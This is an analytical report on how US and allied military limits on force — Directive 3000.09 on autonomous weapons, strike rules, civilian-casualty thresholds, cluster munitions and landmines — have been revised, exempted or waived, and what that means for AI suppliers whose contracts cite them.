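Outside readers disagreed about the purpose of the reissue more than about its content. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered it an inadequate response to the risks, and wrote that it "revises, but does not radically change" the earlier policy. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought it was designed to make autonomous weapons easier to bring into the arsenal. Klare's view is compatible with Horowitz's account, because a clearer process is both harder to skip and easier to get a weapon through. With a floating reference,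 a supplier's contract would have gained a limit on area but lost the rule on jammed drones.

### The order of June 2026

Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The order was partly foreseeable, since Hegseth had begun to reopen the Department's AI guidance in January, seven weeks before OpenAI signed its agreement.

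Section 3(a) does not specify which requirements should change. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and for consistency with the policy in section 2 of the memorandum. Officials could cite that policy either to cut the directive's testing rules or to keep them. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum's introduction attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. But the policy also requires rigorous testing, and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

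The memorandum gives less support to the directive's central phrase. It never mentions human judgment over the use of force, and it refers to "appropriate human oversight" only once, to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition if an operator can correct it after a bad strike, whereas the directive's standard concerns the decision to use force. The memorandum does not require the Department to drop the phrase, but it would not prevent the Department from doing so.

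Once the new guidance is issued, the Secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies must align all their other relevant policies with it, and then review those every year too. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, along with its associated guidance. Biden had signed that policy in October 2024, and it lasted less than 20 months.

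### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth. He worried that 90 days was too short to analyse how changes might endanger US forces. Gallego (2026) asked for information about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail human judgment, and put six questions, with answers due by 26 June:

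1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or from targeting recommendations made by AI?
2. Has the Department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with such weapons to undermine US access to allied bases, territory and airspace?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary manipulates a system to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
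4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons fielded in, or passing through, their territory, and how regularly?
6. What capacity has it assigned to reducing civilian harm from these systems, and does its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have dedicated staff for this?

Most of these questions are about military effectiveness as much as ethics. Gallego argued that a single incident could lead an ally to restrict US bases or overflight, which would give adversaries a reason to provoke such an incident. This is a good argument to put to a Department that wants to move fast, because it gives commanders a self-interested reason to keep the tests. His first question also covers AI that only recommends targets, which the 2023 directive probably leaves out. But an individual senator cannot compel an answer or delay a revision with a letter.

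### The case for an update

The directive has gaps that an update could fill. Hicks approved the current text eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, before language models were used much in military planning. Just Security opposes a complete overhaul but recommends that the Department clarify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" and address what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear where these agents fit in the directive's categories. If autonomy comes to lie mostly in a network that connects many weapons, a policy that assesses one weapon system at a time could miss it.

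Recent fighting has also been hard to fit into the existing categories. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. A revision could bring back a specific rule for lost radio links, or it could equally permit commanders, in explicit terms, to let drones choose new targets when the link fails. A supplier therefore can't tell from the need for an update whether the revision will make its contract stricter.

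### After the deadline

In early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a replacement for the January 2023 version, so the two versions cannot be compared yet.

The Department has meanwhile kept building the organisation that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, four weeks after the directive was due. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported his plans for new career paths and faster links between troops and companies, but no new directive. A memo of 30 November set dates for giving guidance to the joint force, discussing the command's powers with Congress and choosing a commander. Vincent's account of its milestones does not include a revised Directive 3000.09. This omission is weak evidence, since a different office is responsible for the directive.

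The Department may be late. The executive set the deadline for itself, and NSPM-11, by its own terms, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Hegseth may instead have signed a new text without publishing it. The Department cleared all the earlier versions for public release, but section 3(a) does not require it to do so again. The required notice to the defence committees would inform some members of Congress, but OpenAI and the other suppliers might not find out.

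### Why the core has lasted

The directive's history is also the best evidence that customer policy can be durable. Its central requirement survived from November 2012 to at least the summer of 2026, under Barack Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again. The first Trump administration could have rewritten the directive in 2017 but left its substance alone. Inertia was not the only reason. Scharre notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had become a centrepiece of the US position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so a change would have caused diplomatic difficulties.

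This record deserves some weight, but the phrase lasted partly because it leaves "appropriate" undefined and so requires little. For most of those years the technology was also too immature for the requirement to restrict much. DefenseScoop notes that the Department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders can't tell whether senior review ever stopped a weapon. The more specific rules would do more to protect a supplier, but they proved less stable. The 2012 text had two exemptions for autonomous weapons, and the Department considerably widened the one that allowed lethal force. OpenAI's contract cites the testing standard as softened in 2023.

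The United Kingdom began with a firmer commitment and later moved away from it. British ministers told Parliament in 2013 that weapons would always operate under human control, and the Ministry of Defence repeated this in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. The doctrine classed a system as autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, and a House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that this was out of step with other governments' definitions. In 2022 the ministry's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* adopted a more flexible standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", which people could meet by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's internal rules on dependable AI, followed in November 2024 and set out how staff should apply the 2022 policy's ethical principles.

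The British standard thus came to resemble the American one. The ministry could defend the change as more accurate, since some defensive weapons must react faster than a person can approve each shot. But a supplier that had relied on the promise that weapons would always be under human control would be left with a standard whose meaning the customer decides case by case. The change did not require a vote in Parliament.

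### What a yearly review would change

The 2012 directive required a review within five years, but after the 2017 change it no longer set a date for its own renewal. NSPM-11 requires a review every year. A review need not lead to a revision, and yearly reviews could also help the Department fix problems sooner. For example, the Department took ten years to define "specific target group", a term that Scharre says caused considerable confusion.

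Even so, the order makes loosening easier. Until now, an official who wanted to relax the directive had to persuade the Department to begin a long internal process, and without one the existing text stayed in force. Under NSPM-11 the directive comes up for review every year, so the defenders of a rule must win every review to keep it. They could try to reverse a loss at the next review, but by then the Department may have bought weapons that depend on the looser rule. If revisions become routine, the notices to Congress may also attract less attention than a single rewrite after ten years.

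Yearly revisions would also cause more problems for contracts. A floating reference, which follows the directive as it is revised, could change the terms every year. A binding reference to the 2023 text would keep the terms fixed, but they would differ more and more from the rules that troops train on, and the Department could press the company to accept the current version at renewal.

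## Revision of rules on strikes, civilian casualties and restricted munitions

Most other limits the United States has set on its own use of force have burdened commanders more than the core of Directive 3000.09 has, and have not lasted as long. Presidents have replaced or suspended the rules for strikes away from battlefields four times since 2013, and reversed the rules on landmines three times since 2014.

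### Strikes away from battlefields

President Obama issued guidance on 22 May 2013 for "direct action", meaning lethal strikes and capture raids, against terrorist targets outside the United States and outside places his administration classed as areas of active hostilities. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set much stricter tests than the law of war. Before a strike on a named, high-value target, officials needed "near certainty" that the right person was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatant. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials also had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat.

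The guidance allowed exceptions to both near-certainty tests in "extraordinary circumstances", and an agency could ask the president to approve a lawful strike that did not meet the policy. It also stated that it created no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

President Trump replaced the 2013 guidance in October 2017, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *PSP FOIA Document* (2021), which published the new rules. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) kept the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but loosened much of the rest. The 2013 test was whether the individual posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, while the 2017 test was whether the individual's group posed such a threat or was engaged in ongoing hostilities with the United States, so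 an ordinary member could now qualify as a target. Agencies could also propose a "persistent campaign" against a group, and they no longer had to distinguish high-value targets from others.

The civilian standard was also weaker in practice than the 2017 text suggests. The rules permitted "variations", and Biden administration officials who later examined the principles for particular countries found that they often required near certainty only for women and children, and "reasonable certainty" for adult men, according to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. Anyone who compared only the two general texts would have concluded that civilian protection was unchanged. Thomas Bossert, who helped oversee the 2017 rules as Trump's counterterrorism adviser, defended the rules as tailored to a real threat and said nobody should replace them without examining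 their results.

President Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and required White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. His officials first expected to finish their review in 60 days, but the new policy did not appear until October 2022. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* reports that officials had completed the policy by the end of 2021 and that Biden took ten months to approve it.

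The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* restored the president's role in approving named individuals as targets. It required near certainty that a target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and again required near certainty that no non-combatant would be harmed. The president could approve exceptions to these criteria case by case, or in advance in a plan for a whole country. The memorandum revoked the 2017 rules only as the government adopted each country plan, so readers could not tell from the general text which rules applied where.

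Just Security warned in 2022 that the limits "may be ephemeral" because a later administration could repeal them. Trump repealed them on 30 January 2025, ten days after he returned to office, and reinstated his 2017 rules. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), those rules have been the framework for direct action ever since.

In February 2025 Hegseth loosened the limits further by signing a directive that gave US Africa Command more freedom to choose targets and reduced oversight from Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. A senior defence official told CBS that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. Hegseth confirmed the story on X, writing "Correct." CBS could not establish whether other commands had received the same directive,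 and it is unclear how much of the directive went beyond the reinstated 2017 rules.

In March 2026 the US defense secretary complained at a news conference about "stupid rules of engagement" (Human Rights Watch, *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement*, 2026). The remark did not change any rule, and rules of engagement must comply with the law of war regardless of his opinion. But it is further evidence of how the Department's leadership views limits stricter than the law requires.

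The phrase "near certainty" has therefore remained under three presidents, much as "appropriate levels of human judgment" has in Directive 3000.09. Meanwhile, the rules changed on who could be targeted, which officials had to approve a strike and what exceptions were permitted. A supplier who watched only the best-known phrase would have missed most of these changes.

A supplier might also have been unable to monitor the rules, because all three texts were secret when presidents adopted them. The ACLU and The New York Times had to sue to obtain the first two, which the government released in redacted form in 2016 and 2021, according to the ACLU (2022). Biden had suspended the 2017 rules before the public could read them.

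### Expected civilian deaths

Some limits on force are numbers in military orders, which are even easier to change. A *noncombatant cutoff value* is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior official's approval. If the value is 10, a local commander might approve a strike expected to kill eight civilians but would have to refer one expected to kill twelve to a higher headquarters.

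The cutoff value determines who judges whether a strike's expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law of war prohibits attacks that fail this test, but a strike can be lawful or unlawful on either side of the cutoff. Raising the cutoff removes a layer of review from every strike between the old value and the new one.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The rule may still have discouraged commanders from proposing others.

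During the war against Islamic State, the Department let a lower level of command approve more strikes that risked civilian lives. USA Today reported in April 2016 that Central Command, the regional headquarters, had previously decided on these strikes, but that since autumn 2015 the general running the campaign had been able to approve more of them himself. Officials described a sliding scale from zero to ten expected civilian casualties, depending on the target's value and location. Obama was still president, and his near-certainty standard remained in force for strikes elsewhere.

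Israel changed its thresholds much faster. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. The military also set a limit of 500 endangered civilians a day across its planned strikes, but dropped it within days. To target a few senior Hamas leaders, commanders could approve strikes that endangered more than 100 people.

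The Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call had published similar figures in April 2024. Anonymous intelligence officers told them the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that an AI system called Lavender had marked. This threshold matters more when a system produces many more targets, because it then applies to many more strikes.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It told the magazines that it did not use AI to identify people as terrorists, that its systems were tools for analysts, and that it assessed the expected civilian harm for each target individually rather than by category. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had followed the law. The military could assess each target individually and still set a ceiling on what an officer may approve, so the two accounts conflict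 less than they seem to. Outsiders cannot settle the remaining dispute without seeing the orders.

Israel also tightened its rules in November 2023, when it halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, according to The New York Times. The new limit was still much looser than the one before the war. If an AI contract had deferred to these thresholds, its limits would have changed at least twice within about two months, and neither change would have required a published document.

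### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. On 19 June 2008, weeks after more than 100 countries had agreed on the text of a treaty to ban most such weapons, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a more limited American rule. After 2018, the US military was to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, any use of less reliable ones needed approval from a combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region or for a particular function.

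The rule stayed in place throughout Obama's presidency. On 30 November 2017, 13 months before the ban was to begin, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it. His policy let combatant commanders keep approving the older weapons until the military had enough better ones, with no deadline. The Department mainly argued that it had failed to field adequate replacements, and that giving up the old stock without them would put its own troops at risk. Shanahan kept the 1 per cent standard as one way for newly bought munitions to qualify.

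Gates's rule lasted almost nine and a half years, but its most important provision never took effect. The rule was easy to keep while it required only a commander's approval for weapons the United States rarely used. The Department changed it as the deadline for giving up most of its stockpile approached. This supports the prediction that a customer will revise its policy when the policy restricts what it wants to do, and is a reason to be wary of a safeguard that a military promises to apply from a future date.

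### Landmines

American policy on antipersonnel mines distinguishes persistent mines, which can stay live indefinitely, from non-persistent ones, which are built to destroy and deactivate themselves. President Clinton ended the use of persistent mines in 1996, except in the Korean demilitarised zone, and in 2004 George W. Bush's administration announced that this exception would end after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024).

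The rules for non-persistent mines have been far less stable. In June 2014 the Obama administration stopped all production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines, and that September it ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. The June announcement followed what Just Security called "an agonizing five-year wait". Obama put the policy into a presidential directive in January 2016.

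Trump cancelled that directive four years later. Defense Secretary Mark Esper's memorandum of 31 January 2020, *DoD Policy on Landmines*, let combatant commanders authorise non-persistent mines anywhere in the world in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The White House said Obama's restrictions could put US forces at a "severe disadvantage" in a conflict.

The two sides disagreed partly about how reliably non-persistent mines become inactive. Defence officials cited a 6 in 1 million chance that an American mine would still be active after its set period, according to The Washington Times (2020). Ordnance experts have long warned that non-persistent mines fail at high rates, according to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post story published in the Daily Herald. If the official figure holds in the field, it largely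 resolves the objection about mines left behind after a war, but not the objection that a live mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

On 21 June 2022 Biden restored the ban on using anti-personnel landmines outside Korea. He also promised not to export or transfer the mines and to destroy any stock not needed to defend South Korea. The Department of Defense did not issue its implementing policy until 15 March 2023. The senior minority members of four congressional committees wrote to object to the review behind Biden's decision and to ask for the Department's rules, including how commanders could seek waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, they sent the letter in September 2022 and the administration answered in March 2023. Biden's policy lasted less than three and a half years, so six months was a long time to wait for information about it.

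Biden himself set aside the promise on transfers after 29 months to help Ukraine in its war with Russia. On 20 November 2024 his administration announced that it would send Ukraine non-persistent antipersonnel mines. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said Ukraine needed them against Russian troops advancing on foot. The administration agreed to a second shipment twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) described the November decision as a change of policy, but it was closer to a waiver because the rest of the 2022 rules stayed in force.

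Hegseth reversed the rest in a memorandum he signed on 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). Trump had rescinded Biden's presidential policy, and Hegseth withdrew the Department's implementing rules and replaced them with an interim policy, effective immediately. The earlier ban on use outside Korea was presidential policy, not domestic legislation as The Washington Post described it.

Much of Hegseth's text repeats Esper's almost word for word, including the closing assurance that commanders can "properly determine" when mines are necessary. One difference is that Esper's memorandum continued the destruction of persistent mines in inactive stocks, whereas Hegseth's allows the destruction only of mines that are inoperable or unsafe. Hegseth asked for a proposed permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026, and the interim policy stays in force until he signs the permanent one.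 FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from a Quaker lobbying group, describes the result as a return to the policy of 2020.

Both memorandums still kept the commitment not to use persistent mines. They also require every activated mine, including those troops place by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days, which is stricter than the treaty rules the United States has accepted. Some form of limit on persistent mines has lasted almost 30 years, under five presidents from both parties.

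The most likely explanation is that the military gives up little by accepting this limit. A non-persistent mine can block an enemy's advance as well as a persistent one, and is less dangerous to American troops who later cross the same ground. Commanders had no comparable substitute for their old cluster munitions, and the rule restricting them was dropped. The US military has also not used antipersonnel mines widely since the 1991 Gulf War, so even the reversals on non-persistent mines have so far affected plans and stockpiles more than battlefields.

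### How long the rules lasted

The table gives the period from each rule's adoption or announcement to its replacement, suspension or first major change. "Tighter" and "looser" are relative to the previous rule. The American cutoff values are left out because the public record does not show when each one ended.

| Rule | Signed or issued by | In force | Direction | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
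| Strikes: near-certainty guidance | Obama | 22 May 2013 to October 2017 | Tighter | About 4 years 5 months |
| Strikes: group-based rules | Trump | October 2017 to 20 January 2021 | Looser | About 3 years 3 months |
| Strikes: interim White House approval | Biden | 20 January 2021 to October 2022 | Tighter | About 1 year 9 months |
| Strikes: approval of named targets | Biden | October 2022 to 30 January 2025 | Tighter than the 2017 rules | About 2 years 4 months |
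| Strikes: 2017 rules reinstated | Trump | From 30 January 2025 | Looser | Still in force in early 2026 |
| Israel: up to 20 civilians a strike | Israeli military command | 7 October to November 2023, then halved for some targets | Looser | Weeks |
| Cluster munitions: 1 per cent limit after 2018 | Gates | 19 June 2008 to 30 November 2017 | Tighter | 9 years 5 months |
| Cluster munitions: no deadline | Shanahan | From 30 November 2017 | Looser | At least 7 years |
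| Landmines: no persistent mines | Clinton; extended under Bush | From 1996, with an exception for Korea until 2010 | Tighter | Almost 30 years so far |
| Landmines: none outside Korea | Obama | September 2014 to 31 January 2020 | Tighter | 5 years 4 months |
| Landmines: non-persistent mines anywhere | Esper | 31 January 2020 to 21 June 2022 | Looser | 2 years 5 months |
| Landmines: none outside Korea | Biden | 21 June 2022 to 2 December 2025; transfers to Ukraine from November 2024 | Tighter | 3 years 5 months |
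| Landmines: non-persistent mines anywhere (interim) | Hegseth | From 2 December 2025 | Looser | Continuing in 2026 |

Seven of the American rules have ended, not counting Biden's interim one. Their median lifetime was 3 years 5 months. In six cases, a president of the other party ended the rule. The exception is the limit on cluster munitions, which a Republican administration introduced, a Democratic one left in place and another Republican one removed.

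The looser rules did not last longer than the tighter ones. Biden ended both of the earlier loosenings, one after about three years and the other after about two and a half, so the rules seem to have alternated between looser and tighter rather than loosened steadily. But both loosenings returned after he left office, one as the same document and the other with most of the same wording.

The sample is small, and its policies are well known largely because presidents fought over them. A rule that has gone unchanged for 40 years attracts little attention, so a list like this makes policies look shorter-lived than they usually are. The cases are also not independent, because Trump and Biden account for most of the reversals. The median leaves out the rules still in force, including the oldest, so it understates how long such rules tend to last. The table therefore can't provide a failure rate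 for military policies in general, or the odds that the Department will loosen a particular AI rule.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), a larger study by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, avoids some of these problems. It examined how long US executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 survived. It used survival analysis, a method that counts an order still in force as having lasted at least until the data end, instead of discarding it. Thrower found that orders are more at risk of being revoked when the president in office is ideologically far from the one who issued them. This fits the six cases in which the other party ended a rule.

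Her results apply only partly to military policy. Executive orders are mostly public, and many concern routine matters that no successor has a reason to revisit. The rules on strikes were secret memorandums about contested uses of force. A president who wants to change such a memorandum faces less public scrutiny, and commanders may be pressing for it.

Still, Thrower's finding is relevant to the AI contracts of 2026, which all date from Trump's second term. If presidents mainly overturn their opponents' rules, a policy that this administration wrote would be fairly safe for the length of a contract like OpenAI's two-year agreement, which should end well before Trump's term does in January 2029. But OpenAI's contract cites the Biden-era version of Directive 3000.09, which Trump has already moved to replace.

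Every completed rule counted in the median lasted longer than a two-year contract. But a supplier rarely signs on the day a policy takes effect, so its protection depends on how much of the policy's life is left. If a company had signed a two-year contract on a random day between May 2013 and January 2025, the chance that the general rules for strikes would change before it expired would have been about two in three. For landmines, between September 2014 and December 2025, the chance was slightly over one in two, and for cluster munitions, over the life of the Gates rule, it was about one in five. All three periods end with a change, which raises the figures somewhat.

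Some of those changes would have helped a supplier that wanted strict limits. A company that signed in 2020 with a floating reference to the strike rules would have gained protection when Biden suspended them in January 2021. One that signed in early 2024 with the same kind of reference would have lost protection a year later. A binding dated reference would have kept the looser 2017 rules as the first company's contractual limit and the stricter 2022 rules as the second's.

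## Waivers and exemptions

A limit on weapons can lose its effect without any change to its text. For example, a defence ministry might require a panel of officials to approve any armed drone heavier than 20 kilograms. If the minister lets the army field one 30-kilogram drone without the panel's approval, that is a *waiver*, official permission not to follow a rule in a given case. A 10-kilogram drone needs no waiver because it falls under an *exemption*, a class of cases the rule never covered. If the ministry raises the threshold to 50 kilograms, it has revised the rule.

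If a ministry revises its policy and publishes the new text, a supplier can compare it with the old one. But a waiver may be recorded only in a signed memo, and an exemption only in an official's note that the rule did not apply.

### Weapons that skip senior review

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to everything that can kill without an operator. It excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A House bill would require the Department to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill's sponsors therefore seem to think that the current text does not cover AI-made target lists and operational plans.

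Early work on a weapon is also free of senior review. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 text, told reporters it does not cover science and technology, the phase of laboratory work and field experiments. Fielding, which needs the second approval, means making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A prototype therefore needs approval before troops use it in combat, but not before they try it out. This boundary may become harder to maintain because Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "continuous field experimentation" with AI in operators' hands.

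A weapon in formal development can still skip senior review if its intended use falls into one of four exempt classes: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of bases and crewed platforms, supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal weapons such as jammers. Weapons in the last three classes may target only equipment, not people. The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers only defence against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, the kind that the Patriot and Aegis missile defences are built to stop.

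These classes depend on how officials describe a weapon's purpose. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". A drone over enemy territory is always in danger, so almost any weapon it carries could count as defending it. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could fight an enemy tank formation it came across as long as it did not target people, even though the tanks would have people inside. The example is extreme, and the robot would still need a supervising operator, testing and a legal review, but the directive does not define "defending".

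An exemption is also no finding that a weapon is safe. Patriot launchers, which belong to an exempt class, fired in error in 2003.

Two provisions make it harder for the exemptions to grow unnoticed inside the Department. Officials must document each exemption, and commanders in the field need senior approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For example, a commander who loses radio contact with semi-autonomous drones would need that approval before switching them to a mode in which they choose their own targets. But the directive doesn't give the public or suppliers a right to see the documents.

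### How "areas of active hostilities" spread

An exemption can grow much faster when the customer decides where it applies. Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but it did not apply in "areas of active hostilities". The published text did not define the phrase, and the executive decided which places qualified. In those places, the military could use its ordinary rules under the law of war.

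| Date | Places treated as areas of active hostilities |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | Afghanistan |
| September 2014 | Iraq and Syria added |
| August 2016 | Sirte, in Libya, added; removed in January 2017 |
| Early 2017 | Parts of three provinces of Yemen added |
| 29 March 2017 | Parts of Somalia added, for at least 180 days |

The public learned of some of these decisions only by chance. In September 2014 Yahoo News asked the White House about reports that a missile had killed civilians in the Syrian village of Kafr Daryan. A spokeswoman replied that the near-certainty standard did not cover the strikes then under way in Syria and Iraq. The New York Times reported the decisions on Yemen and Somalia, which Trump made within ten weeks of taking office.

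By the end of March 2017, the guidance no longer covered all or part of five countries where the United States was carrying out strikes, though nobody had changed it. Some of these exemptions were reasonable, because rules for isolated strikes on individuals fitted poorly with a war against Islamic State, which held cities and front lines. The exemptions for Yemen and Somalia are harder to justify this way. The United States was already striking targets in both when Obama issued the guidance, and they were among the places it was most clearly meant for. The exemptions meant that Trump could loosen the rules there months before he replaced the guidance in October.

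The wider exemption allowed strikes under looser rules but did not require them. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command, said in March 2017 that he did not want to turn Somalia into a free-fire zone. The exemption made the protection of civilians there depend more on the commander's own restraint.

Even if a contract had required strikes to follow the 2013 guidance and specified the version by date, that requirement would have lost its effect in one place after another without the Department breaching the contract.

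### Who can waive the review

Weapons that do need senior review can avoid it through a waiver. Under paragraph 4.2 of the directive, the Deputy Secretary may waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The request can come from the under secretary for policy, for research and engineering, or for acquisition and sustainment, or from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency has passed.

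A waiver also needs fewer officials to agree than an approval does. Three officials must approve a weapon at each stage, so any one of them can block it. A waiver needs only a request from one official and the Deputy Secretary's agreement. If one official refuses approval, nothing in paragraph 4.2 prevents another from requesting a waiver instead.

However, the power covers only paragraph 1.2.c of the directive, which requires the review, and section 4, which sets it out.

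| Requirement | Can the Deputy Secretary waive it under paragraph 4.2? |
|---|---|
| Senior approval before formal development | Yes |
| Senior approval before fielding | Yes |
| The reviewers' checks on human judgment, risks to non-targets and test plans | Yes |
| A design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No |
| Realistic testing and verification | No |
| A legal review of the weapon | No; a separate paragraph also requires it |
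| Use in accordance with the law of war | No |

Under a waiver, the weapon must still allow for appropriate human judgment, but three senior officials no longer have to verify that it does. This matters because "appropriate" is a loose standard that means little until someone with authority applies it.

There is still a good case for having a waiver power. Officials facing an emergency may break or repeal a rule that allows no exceptions, whereas a waiver leaves the rule in place for the next weapon. Similarly, Biden's landmine policy remained in place after he decided to send mines to Ukraine.

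### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 created a second, potentially much wider waiver power. The Department of War memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the under secretary's office and said of barriers such as testing and contracting, "we are blowing up these barriers".

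Because Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement, the board could, on a plain reading of the memorandum, waive the directive's testing rules, which the Deputy Secretary cannot waive under paragraph 4.2. But the memorandum does not mention the directive, and a lawyer could argue that a general power to remove barriers does not override the specific procedure for weapons. Much of the board's work may concern ordinary delays, since the list of blockers includes hiring and permission to connect software to military networks. There is no public record of the board waiving a rule on autonomous weapons.

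Congress has set few rules on AI models that the board cannot waive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Congress has not legislated on the Department's use of AI models or their reliability. It has told the Department to write a framework for assessing them by June 2027. But it set no substantive performance thresholds, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act, so the Department will choose the standards itself.

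*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a commentary on government contracting, argues that the memorandum turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". It adds that retirements, buyouts and staff cuts are shrinking the acquisition workforce, which must exercise the discretion the memorandum calls for. The staffing problem is the more practical worry, because how carefully a waiver request is reviewed depends on the people who assess it.

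The under secretary who sets up the board, Emil Michael in 2026, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and one of the four who can request a waiver. This is a further difficulty because the same official is responsible for both removing delays and deciding whether they are justified.

Hegseth has since made it more uncomfortable for officials to refuse requests. In a memorandum of 5 November 2026 on weapons against drones, he ordered them to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The memorandum keeps legal reviews, and many of these weapons are probably exempt from senior review anyway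 because they defend bases against equipment. But customer policy consists entirely of self-imposed restrictions, and officials who must report every refusal have a reason to approve requests.

### What officials have said about reviews and waivers

The only clear public statement about the use of senior review is from March 2019, when a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations, either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver. The first is plausible even if nobody evaded the policy, since the best-known autonomous weapons were exempt defensive systems and the most advanced new projects were still experiments. But the statement does not rule out waivers, and it means that the review had not stopped any weapon in the more than six years since the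 directive was issued.

Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. On 30 January 2023 the Department told campaigners against autonomous weapons that it could not comment on specific weapons. That August a senior official said the review process had started, but that he did not know how much he could discuss "because it's not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. He also said that officials were putting the new version's rigour into practice. In September a spokesperson again declined to discuss any particular system and gave no reason.

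In November 2023, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing such weapons.

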